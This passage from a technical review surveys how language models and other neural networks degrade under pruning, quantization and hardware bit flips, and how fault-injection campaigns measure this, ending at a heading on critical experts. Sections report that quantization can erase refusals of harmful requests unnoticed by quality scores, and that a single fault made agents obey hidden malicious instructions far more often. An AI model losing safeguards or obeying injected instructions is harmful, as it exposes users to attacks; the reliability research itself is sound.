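The other decision is what to count as a loss. Engineers who design a conventional system for partial failure list its degraded modes in advance. Avižienis and colleagues give slow service, limited service and emergency service as examples, and they expect a specification to state how often and how severely the system may fail for each class of fault. Nobody can list a neural network's degraded modes by reading its weights, because each weight serves many functions. Testers have to find out what the network can still do after damage, and they usually start by measuring average accuracy.

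Most of the evidence on losses that averages hide comes from pruning and quantization rather than hardware faults. These changes are gentler than random faults, but they do test whether performance can fall on part of a task while the average stays steady.

In an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers from scratch at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest weights during training. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and checked whether accuracy on each class had changed differently from the overall average.

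| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes that moved differently |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but accuracy on 170 classes rose or fell significantly relative to the rest. The classes that lost accuracy lost more than the others gained. Some of these 170 are false positives, since 1,000 tests at the 5 percent level should produce about 50 significant results by chance. Counts of 58 and 68 therefore mean very little, but 170 is well above 50, and 637 is far too many to be chance.

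Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, but they compare 8-bit weights with 90 percent pruning, which also lowers average accuracy far more. At the same average accuracy of 76.46 percent, the 8-bit networks had more affected classes than the pruned ones.

They also compared the most common answer of the pruned networks with that of the unpruned ones on each photograph. At 90 percent pruning, the two answers differed on about 10 percent of the test images. Many of these images are hard to classify. The unpruned networks got only 40 percent of them right, and 85 participants in a study judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of other images. Such disagreements are also common without pruning. Networks with 16-bit weights, which had lost almost no accuracy, disagreed with the originals on 2,019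 images, and those with half their weights pruned disagreed on 2,193. Most of the disagreement at 50 percent pruning therefore looks like ordinary variation. At 90 percent pruning, the networks disagreed on 5,136 images, well above that level of variation.

Pruning also made the networks less tolerant of degraded images. At 90 percent pruning, accuracy relative to the unpruned networks fell by 40 percent on photographs with one kind of speckled noise, but by only 8 percent on photographs with altered brightness. A network that seems to cope with damage when tested on clean photographs may therefore do much worse on noisy ones.

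Language models show the same pattern. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned two older kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, by eight methods at five levels from 20 to 99 percent. They trained each combination 30 times on each of four text-classification tasks. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With half of BERT's weights removed, the pruned and unpruned models disagreed on 5 to 26 percent of these sentence pairs, depending on the method. With 90 percent removed, they disagreed on 13 to 66 percent. A network that gave every pair the same answer would disagree with the unpruned model on about two thirds of them, so the upper end of that range probably marks a total collapse. Both methods that removed weights at random, the closest match to accidental damage, had reached it.

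Accuracy fell much more on the examples where the models disagreed than on average over all examples, partly by definition, because an example can't turn from right to wrong if the models' answers agree. Tropeano and colleagues found that the disagreements were concentrated among the examples with the most influence on training, though the texts on which the models disagreed were at most a few percent harder to read than the rest. They did not test the kind of model behind present-day chatbots.

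Average accuracy can also stay level because changes cancel out. If 7 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 6 percent go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point although 13 percent of the answers have changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites measurements by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization flipped between 5 and 13.6 percent of answers while accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. It also cites work by Hua and colleagues on 50 quantized models, where up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores hardly changed.

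### Losing a whole ability

The losses described so far were on particular examples of one task, but a language model can do many tasks, and damage can remove its ability to do one of them almost completely. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted blocks of layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. One of these, Llama-3.2-1B, has 16 blocks. With one block removed, it kept at least 75 percent of every ability except mathematics. With two removed, it could no longer do any function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program, and it kept only 7 percent of its original score in mathematics and 43 percent in following instructions.

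After subtracting what guessing would earn, Dhoka and colleagues found nothing left of the general knowledge score, even though the raw score had held up best, at 76 percent of the original. The test offers four options, so guessing earns 25 percent, and the intact model scored only 32 percent. A degradation curve should include the score expected from guessing, because without it a lost ability may appear to have survived.

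Performance on function calling and mathematics collapsed in all four models. Both tasks require a long answer with every part correct, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the model to prefer one option. *UniComp* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights pruned. Its score for choosing the most plausible ending to a passage fell from 79 to 68 percent, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 77 to 19 percent.

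To separate the effect of a test's form from that of its content, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. When they pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They also looked at the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both forms. For 12 percent of these in English, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but could no longer produce it.

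The models had mostly retained the right answers. In these cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the candidates, and the model outputs only the top one. When Wen and colleagues let the models try ten times, pruning hardly changed how often the right answer appeared at least once. That supports the idea that damage weakens distributed knowledge instead of deleting it, but a user who gets only one answer still sees the error. The scoring also counts some mild errors as failures. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model answered "the 15th century", where the intact one had answered "Around 1427".

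It is hard to predict which ability will degrade first. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compared twelve models. Mild pruning damaged question answering least in the Qwen3 series, and in some cases improved it, but in the Gemma series the mildest pruning damaged it most. Neither size nor length of training alone explained the differences, so a result for one model is weak evidence that another will lose its abilities in the same order.

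### When the lost ability is a safeguard

Models can also lose the ability to refuse harmful requests, which ordinary quality tests don't measure. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of six language models and various quantization formats. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point drop occurred in a version of Llama-3.2-1B with 4-bit weights, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

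The number of bits alone did not determine the outcome. Two widely used 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, produced seven of the nine cases in 11 combinations. A third format, GGUF, produced none in 22 combinations at 4 to 8 bits, and the other two cases came from its 2-bit and 3-bit versions. The evidence is limited because the models had at most about 7 billion weights, the prompts were single requests in English, and another language model judged the answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 90 percent of the items it checked, and its verdicts did not overturn any of the nine cases.

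*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or even improved trustworthiness. A quality score may also miss the change when a model starts refusing harmless requests. Anyone who relies on refusals therefore has to measure them separately after any change to the weights. Finding out whether random bit flips affect refusals in the same way as compression requires a separate test.

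### What simulated brain lesions add

Psychologists have long damaged networks to model the effects of brain injury. Hinton and Shallice (1991) built a network that reads words and damaged it in three ways: cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to activations. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) recount in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that the damaged network showed characteristics of acquired dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. An intact network of this kind settles into a stable pattern for each word. Damage distorts the region of starting states that lead to each pattern, so a written word can lead to the stable pattern of a related word. The damage thus produced a recognisable kind of mistake, even though it was not aimed at any particular word.

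Early researchers mostly found that the type of damage made no difference, and many later researchers used a single type without comment. Guest and colleagues tested whether the type matters, using a network that links the names, appearance and descriptions of 48 things. They trained it 20 times on each of two sets of descriptions with very similar structures, and damaged it in four ways at many strengths. Then they gave it the visual features of an animal or an artefact, such as a tool or vehicle, and checked whether it produced the right name.

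| Damage | Harder to name, first training set | Harder to name, second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cut connections | no difference | artefacts |
| Noise on weights | animals | animals, by less |
| Removed units | animals, slightly | artefacts, slightly |
| Scaled-down weights | animals | artefacts |

In the networks trained on the second set, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more than animals, while adding noise did the reverse. Which knowledge appeared more fragile therefore depended on the type of damage tested. The differences are small, and when Guest and colleagues repeated the work with 20 variants of the second training set, only the results for cut connections and for noise were reasonably consistent. They attribute the effect to statistical features of the training data, such as how many properties each item has and which properties occur together.

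In a second network, however, which carries out everyday sequences of actions, every form of damage except scaling had equivalent effects. Deleting weights may therefore sometimes be a fair substitute for flipping bits or adding noise, but a tester has to show that the results agree for the network and functions in question, even if the test is only meant to find which function fails first.

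## Measuring tolerance by injecting faults

Engineers have long used fault injection on conventional hardware and software. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) reports an early study of deep networks. The researchers flipped single bits at random in a simulated chip that ran four image classifiers, making 3,000 flips in each storage element they tested. Most flips had no effect, and only those in high-order bits were likely to cause wrong answers. In the classifier AlexNet, 0.38 percent of flips changed the top answer when the chip used 32-bit floating-point numbers, compared with 7.19 percent when it used a 32-bit fixed-point format that covered a far wider range than the network needed.

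A year later, *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) injected faults into networks running on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), which was fast enough to test many fault rates. The researchers checked the method against a real chip whose memory made errors at low voltage, and the simulated and measured error rates differed by 12 percent on average. In all six networks, accuracy stayed level at low fault rates and fell steeply at high ones, usually with a gradual decline in between. Fault-injection studies of language models use much the same procedure.

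### The steps of a campaign

1. Measure the intact network on a task that it does well. The baseline must include everything except the fault. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), for example, converts weights to 8-bit integers before flipping a bit, so its baseline goes through the same conversion without the flip.

2. Make the runs repeatable. Language models often pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so an answer can change without any fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, avoided this by always taking the likeliest token. Where runs still vary, the tester needs many intact runs as well as damaged ones.

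3. Choose the level of injection. The quickest method changes a weight or an activation in the network's own software, but then only the network's numbers can go wrong. Flipping a bit in a processor instruction's data can also corrupt a memory address. Simulating the circuit shows how a fault reaches the instructions in the first place, but it is very slow, and manufacturers don't publish the designs of their latest GPUs. Irradiating a real chip is the most realistic option and the hardest to repeat.

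4. Draw the places and times of the faults from the fault model. In conventional software, *Checkpoint Placement for Systematic Fault-Injection Campaigns* (2023) describes recording one fault-free execution, the golden run, and counting one possible fault for every bit at every time step.

5. Inject the fault, run the test, and restore the intact weights before the next trial. Otherwise the damage accumulates.

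6. Classify the outcome. The usual classes are no change, a wrong result without warning, and a crash. Networks need a further definition of "wrong", because their outputs include scores that may shift slightly without consequence. Li and colleagues used four: a new top answer, a top answer from outside the original top five, and a change of more than 10 or more than 20 percent in the confidence score. For language models it also helps to separate fluent wrong answers from garbage, which a user can recognise.

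7. Report the spread and the worst runs along with the mean.

The third and fourth steps can change the result even when the rest of the test is done correctly. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) compared uniformly random flips with the errors of real memory chips at low voltage, which were more common at higher addresses. Both methods captured how often programs masked the errors, but as the number of faults grew, the random flips produced more crashes and fewer silent errors than the real fault patterns. Injecting faults uniformly at random could therefore underestimate how often silent errors occur.

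### How many trials are enough

Suppose one fault in a thousand makes a network collapse. The chance of seeing at least one collapse in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent at n = 2,995. A tester needs about 3/p trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event with probability p. By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees no collapse in 1,000 trials can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. In the previous section's fleet of 1,000 machines, with an expected 128 flips per period, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean a collapse every two or three periods.

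A trial here means injecting a new fault. Running one damaged network on 1,000 questions measures the effect of that fault precisely, but counts as only one trial.

Many campaigns choose how many faults to inject based on a target margin of error. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) aimed to estimate, to within one percentage point at 99 percent confidence, the share of bit flips that change an image classifier's top answer. Testing every possible flip in a small classifier's activations required 9.4 million injections. An established sampling method required 740,354 injections and took over seven hours, while their method required 34,934 and took 28 minutes. Its estimates were within the target margin of the exhaustive results.

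The saving comes from stratified sampling. Bires and colleagues group the values that a given flip would change by similar amounts, take more samples from groups that are common or hard to predict, then weight each group's failure rate by how often its values occur. The same idea works for bit positions. In a uniform campaign of 1,600 flips on float16 weights, about 100 hit the top exponent bit. A tester could instead assign 800 flips to that bit and 800 to the other fifteen, then weight the two groups' failure rates by 1/16 and 15/16. The result would still estimate the failure rate for random flips, but with eight times as many samples of the most dangerous ones.

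A margin of one percentage point may be enough to compare two designs. But it is ten times the one-in-a-thousand rate in the example, so a design that meets it could still collapse in rare cases.

### Single flips in three language models

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 tasks. Nine tasks were multiple-choice, and four required a longer answer in mathematics or programming. They ran each question ten times, with one random bit flip each time. The flip changed either a weight, to simulate a memory fault, or an activation, to simulate a computation fault.

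They also chose when to inject the fault. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and caches the results. It then processes the last prompt token to produce the first token of its answer. After that, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, a stage called decoding. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for three of the tasks, averaged over the three models.

| Task and type of fault | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
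|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), computation | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ, memory | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), computation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, memory | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval (programming), computation | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval, memory | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The largest average losses in the campaign were 4.25 points on BoolQ, among the multiple-choice tasks, and 5.01 points on HumanEval, among the longer ones. Some individual models lost slightly more, with Phi dropping 4.65 points on BoolQ and Gemma 5.31 on HumanEval. On average, a single flip at the worst stage removed about an eighth of the models' margin over guessing on BoolQ, where guessing earns 50 percent, and about an eighth of their score on HumanEval, where the intact models solved only 42 percent of the problems.

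The stage matters because each test is scored differently. In a multiple-choice test the first token is the answer, so a wrong activation does direct harm only while the model is producing that token. In a long answer, a wrong weight affects every remaining token, while a wrong activation enters the calculation once. Some steps are also more sensitive than others. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one mathematics answer, accuracy stayed near full at most steps but fell by up to 10 percent at two of them. They suspect that sensitive steps produce important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation.

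These models consist of about 30 similar blocks of layers, and faults reduced accuracy more in the last three or four. On the science questions of the ARC test, Phi scored between 81.3 and 82.2 percent with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 percent with one in the last three. Later blocks can dilute a corrupted activation, but few remain after a fault near the end.

The differences inside the last block were larger. Each block contains a layer that expands the list of activations, from 3,072 to 16,384 numbers in Phi, and another that narrows it again. Faults in the expanding layer did the least harm. Faults in the narrowing layer cut BoolQ accuracy from 82–85 percent to 72–77 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that expansion spreads an error over many values and narrowing concentrates it. But the narrowing layer is also the last step in its block, so its position may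 account for part of the difference.

The position of the flipped bit mattered most. In Phi on BoolQ, flipping the top exponent bit of an activation during prefill reduced accuracy from 84.0 to 62.8 percent, while flipping any other bit left it at 80.4 percent or higher. The top exponent bit alone would lower the average over all sixteen bits by 21.2/16, or 1.3 points, and the measured average loss over random bits in this setting was 1.29 points. Nearly all of the average loss may therefore come from this one bit. Random answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so a loss of 1.29 points is what would result if about one flip in 26 turned the answer into a guess and the rest changed nothing.

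Number formats differed as the arithmetic of the previous section suggests. Quantized integers recovered best from a flip, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

Bit flips in the cache that holds the context lowered ARC scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, less than flips in the weights did. These figures are averages, and faults in one layer did more damage. Phi scored 82.5 percent with faults in the cache of layer 8 but 73.3 percent with faults in the cache of layer 9.

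Huang and colleagues then compared Phi with a mixture-of-experts version, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Computation faults affected both versions about equally. Memory faults during prefill lowered the mixture-of-experts version's score by 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on BoolQ, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 for the ordinary version, because many bit flips hit experts that the question did not use. The component that selects the experts was very sensitive to faults, but it holds less than 0.1 percent of the weights.

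This advantage applies to each fault, but the mixture-of-experts version would also have more faults. It has 41.9 billion weights, 11 times as many as the ordinary version, so at the same rate per bit it would have 11 times as many flips. A flip in an unused expert also stays in memory, where it can affect a later question that uses that expert.

Phi's average over all 13 tasks fell from 65.5 percent to 64.0 with one bit flip and to 61.9 with two flips in the same weight. The loss more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, though Huang and colleagues call the difference slight. Two random flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit, which may explain most of the increase.

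### Four proposed mitigations

Huang and colleagues propose four changes to the software, each based on one of these patterns.

The first is to run only the narrowing layers in 8-bit integers. With a computation fault at the first token, this raised Phi's accuracy from 81.8 to 83.0 percent on ARC and from 79.4 to 81.7 percent on BoolQ. But it also lowered accuracy without faults by 0.8 points on ARC and 1.1 on BoolQ. By these figures, average accuracy improves only if such faults affect more than 39 percent of answers on ARC, or 31 percent on BoolQ. No machine in normal use has a fault rate near that, so the method needs a conversion that loses almost no accuracy.

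The second is to check selected layers with checksums. A layer multiplies a table of activations A by a table of weights W to get an output table Y. Adding up the rows of A and multiplying the result by W must give the same numbers as adding up the rows of Y, apart from rounding. A mismatch reveals an error in the multiplication. Huang and colleagues applied the check only to layers that do not increase the number of activations. It prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss while covering about 31 percent of the multiplication work. They estimated the overhead by counting operations, not by timing the system.

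The third is to generate the first token twice and start again if the two copies differ. This caught 82.2 percent of the harmful computation faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4 percent. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, which both copies use. It also offers little protection against a flipped weight that stays in memory, because both copies would usually contain the same mistake.

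The fourth is to put more worked examples in the prompt. Going from no examples to ten raised Phi's accuracy on ARC under faults from 78.5 to 81.8 percent, while its accuracy without faults hardly changed. The best number of examples depends on the task, and a very long prompt can make the answers worse.

### Faults in processor instructions

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults one level lower. They flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read, while six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights were running. An average of 21.7 percent of runs went wrong with one flip, and 85.6 percent did with eight.

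That rise is what we would expect if each flip acted independently. If each flip has a 78.3 percent chance of doing nothing, the chance that all eight do nothing is 0.783⁸, or 14.1 percent, so 85.9 percent of runs should be abnormal. The figures are no evidence that the first few faults weaken the model's resistance to later ones.

Crashes became the main type of failure as the number of flips grew. More than 90 percent of them came from identifiable errors such as illegal memory addresses and invalid registers. Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent errors through the machine code and found that 89 percent were numerical, often with enormous deviations. In one case a flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11 percent came from addresses that were wrong but still legal, so the program wrote a correct number in the wrong place.

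Silent errors also depended more on which bit was flipped than crashes did. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit value caused silent errors in about 24 percent of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama models, compared with less than 1 percent for low-order bits. Crashes occurred at broadly similar rates whichever bit was flipped, because an error in any bit of an address can cause one. Protecting the top exponent bit would remove many silent errors but leave most of the crashes.

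### Fluent wrong answers and garbage

Users can see from a crash that something is wrong, but a model with flipped bits in its weights can keep running and produce corrupted answers. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted such answers into four types: garbage tokens, drift into another language, fluent text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stop too early. They tested models on competition mathematics and programming problems, at rates from one flip in 10¹² bits to one in 10⁴, with ten trials per setting.

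At low bit-flip rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but wrong. In mathematics, language drift and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and most corrupted answers were eventually garbage. In programming, the change was abrupt, and every corrupted answer was garbage above one flip in 10⁹ bits.

At one flip in 10⁹ bits, the previous section's model with 8 billion weights receives about 128 flips, about eight of which hit a top exponent bit, so garbage output is unsurprising. At one in 10¹², 88 percent of runs have no flips, so a set of ten includes only one or two damaged runs. Most of the fluent wrong answers at that rate are probably mistakes that the intact model would have made anyway. To find out how many mistakes the flips added, a tester would have to compare the wrong answers with the intact model's mistakes or inject exactly one flip per run.

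However, bit flips can produce fluent errors. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. With two flipped bits in one weight, some agents wrote coherent text and correctly formatted commands that contained a wrong number or an unjustified change to a payment. A format check could not catch these errors. The damaged word-reading network of 1986 failed in a similar way when it produced the complete meaning of the wrong word.

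### Why the results differ

The results of the three campaigns on language models seem to conflict on how often a fault does harm and where the models are weak. Much of the conflict arises because the campaigns injected different faults and counted different outcomes.

| Campaign | What the flips change | Flips per run | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | one weight or activation | 1, or 2 in the same weight | a wrong final answer |
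| Chai and colleagues | data used by GPU instructions | 1 to 8 | a crash or any changed token |
| Wen, Ma and colleagues | weights throughout the model or in one component | from almost none to millions | a failed problem, sorted by type of error |

Huang and colleagues report losses of a few points, while Chai and colleagues report that a fifth of runs go wrong. Most of the failures Chai and colleagues count are crashes, which Huang and colleagues' method leaves out because flipping a weight or activation doesn't send the program to an illegal address. Chai and colleagues also count a changed word as an error even when the answer is still right.

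The two studies also differ on which layers are weakest. Chai and colleagues found weak layers near the start of some models, such as the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, while Huang and colleagues found the last few blocks weakest. Huang and colleagues kept the bit and the position within the block fixed and examined only the first token of an answer, while Chai and colleagues varied both and examined whole outputs. Chai and colleagues also spread 5,000 runs over as many as 36 layers and excluded runs in which the fault had no visible effect on the component. The deeper models therefore had fewer than 200 runs per layer, so a small peak at a single layer may be due to chance.

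The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of components by vulnerability. Chai and colleagues measured how often an error visible in a component's output went on to spoil the answer, and found that the most vulnerable component was the output head, which turns the last activations into scores for each possible token. Wen, Ma and colleagues applied the same rate of flips per bit to every component, so larger components received more flips, and found the output head less sensitive than the main layers. One group of layers, the multilayer perceptrons, typically held over 60 percent of the weights. The first measure shows where an error is most dangerous once it has occurred, and the second shows which component contributes most to the risk of the whole model.

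Neither campaign settles whether larger models are more tolerant. Chai and colleagues found a lower overall failure rate in the larger model of each family, but mixed results on individual tasks. Because instruction-level injection is so slow, they tested each task with a single question or passage. Their finding that mathematics held up well may therefore reflect the one problem they used.

Fault-injection results are also hard to compare for conventional software. *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* (2024) shows that building the same program with a different runtime (the supporting code it runs on) can greatly change its set of possible faults.

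### How a campaign can mislead

A network that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, the three models of Huang and colleagues scored 44 percent when intact. Computation faults at the first token lowered the score by 0.5 points and memory faults by 0.4, although on BoolQ the computation faults had been seven times as harmful. Testing only on MMMLU would therefore suggest that neither kind of fault has much effect. On XCOPA, where guessing earns 50 percent and the intact models scored 56, the loss of 1.3 points looks just as small but is almost a quarter of the margin over guessing. Huang and colleagues warn that noise dominates such results.

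Faults in places the network never reads also make it look tolerant. For HumanEval, Huang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens and chose a random step for each decoding fault, so some faults fell after the end of the answer. If a typical answer had 100 tokens, about 80 percent of the faults would come too late to matter, and the measured loss of 0.6 points would imply a loss of about 3 points from faults that came in time. Similarly, a language model reads only the rows of its input table for the tokens in the text, so most flips in that table have no effect on a given question.

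*ProFIPy* (2020), a tool for conventional software, avoids wasted trials by first running the program without faults and then injecting faults only into code that ran. A tester who uses this method on a neural network has to convert the measured error rate into a rate for all faults before combining it with the physical fault rate to estimate reliability. If the network uses 20 percent of the places where faults can occur, and 10 percent of faults in those places cause an error, then 2 percent of all faults cause an error.

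Leaving the dangerous bits out of a test has a similar effect. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) flipped only fraction bits in the language model GPT-2, and perplexity rose significantly in only one of the ten layers tested. Even if the flips were harmless in all ten layers, testing at the 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40 percent of the time. The experiment is evidence of tolerance to small numerical errors, but it did not test flips in the exponent.

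Averages can mislead even when the sampling is sound. In the *Ares* experiments, 100 damaged copies of a digit-reading network had a mean error of 12.2 percent and a median of 6.8 percent at one fault rate, because a few bad copies raised the mean. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), 26 of 500 randomly damaged copies of a small language model collapsed, while most stayed close to normal. A test of ten such copies would have included no collapsed copy 59 percent of the time.

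Rubey and colleagues ran 6,814 trials with agents, including over 2,400 without faults. On smart-home tasks, faults lowered accuracy from 75.6 to 71.4 percent but increased average output length by 51 percent. Across all three benchmarks, 96 percent of the extra output came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. The typical run with faults was only a little longer than one without, so an operator would see a few runaway processes rather than a general slowdown.

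The average also hid a security problem. Rubey and colleagues measured how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they were processing, and on average faults changed this by less than two percentage points. They then repeated the whole test with one fault that had made an agent obey such an instruction. Attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time instead of 31, and in a set of tasks involving the messaging service Slack, 92 percent of the time instead of 57. The agent's success at its ordinary tasks rose from 56 to 58 percent, so a routine quality check would have missed the fault.

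## Finding the few weights and bits that can bring a network down

Random fault injection measures typical damage well, but a few thousand injections will almost never hit one particular weight among billions. Some language models depend so heavily on a few weights or activations that losing one of them ruins the model. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on compressing models, not on testing their reliability.

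### From outlier channels to single weights

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, converted language models to 8-bit numbers and found that the simplest method failed on the largest model, which had 13 billion weights. Its perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size in the same format. The method failed because a few channels had values up to 20 times larger than the rest. All the numbers in a group share one scale, so a few huge values leave too few steps to distinguish the ordinary ones. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, the roughly 150,000 outlying values in a passage of text all fell in six channels.

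Dettmers and colleagues then set the outlier channels to zero. These were about 0.1 percent of all channels, but zeroing them raised perplexity to between 7 and 11 times its normal value. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels raised it by about 0.1 percent.

Two years later, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described massive activations, which are even more concentrated than outlier channels. Each is a single number at a single token, whereas an outlier channel is large for many tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, each layer produces about 40,000 activations for a short sentence. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations don't lie in the channels that meet the earlier definition of an outlier.

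Setting these four massive activations to zero in one early layer made perplexity overflow to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent, below the 40 percent expected from guessing. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect. But when Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its average over many texts, the model worked as well as before. The massive activations therefore carry almost no information about the text. They are constants that the rest of the model depends on, and they are stored in one place, much as an item in a local representation has its own memory location.

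The need for such constants seems to come from attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention divides a total of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, even when none of them is relevant. Massive activations draw most of this total to tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first word or a full stop. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the outliers to this division and describes them as a hidden scaling factor. Models with an explicit scaling factor did not develop the outliers, and they trained and compressed better. Sun and colleagues likewise prevented massive activations by adding trainable constants to the attention mechanism. The uneven importance therefore comes from one common design and is not something every network must learn.

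Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations to individual weights. In Llama-7B, deleting one such "super weight" raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Guessing would score about 29 percent, so the model kept roughly a sixth of its margin over guessing. Deleting 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2 percent.

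Without the super weight, the massive activation shrank by 75 percent, and the model gave far too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81 percent probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent. Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

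Accidental bit flips will hardly ever hit a super weight. At the rate assumed earlier, one flip per 10¹² bits between reloads, a given 16-bit weight has a 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of being hit in each period. A flip in the top exponent bit of any one of the same model's 8 billion weights is about 500 million times as likely. Super weights matter more for deliberate damage and for compression, which changes every weight at once.

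### A partial replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set published super weights to zero in five models. ARC-Easy is a test of school science questions with four options each.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
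| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity collapsed in all five models, but OLMo-7B kept almost three quarters of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy. A 4,400-fold rise in perplexity means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens fell by that factor. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, though, the model only has to rank the right option first, and it often still does when all four probabilities are badly wrong. The damage may also have been incomplete, because Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo-7B and the replication removed two.

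Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their test can't establish this, because they chose weights by size instead of looking for the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues had used. A super weight need not be the largest weight, so the test may have missed super weights in these five models. The result does show that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, exceed those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83, yet deleting them did no measurable harm.

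The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 passages of text. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model, though, so a weight that produces a spike is a candidate that still needs a deletion test.

### Critical experts

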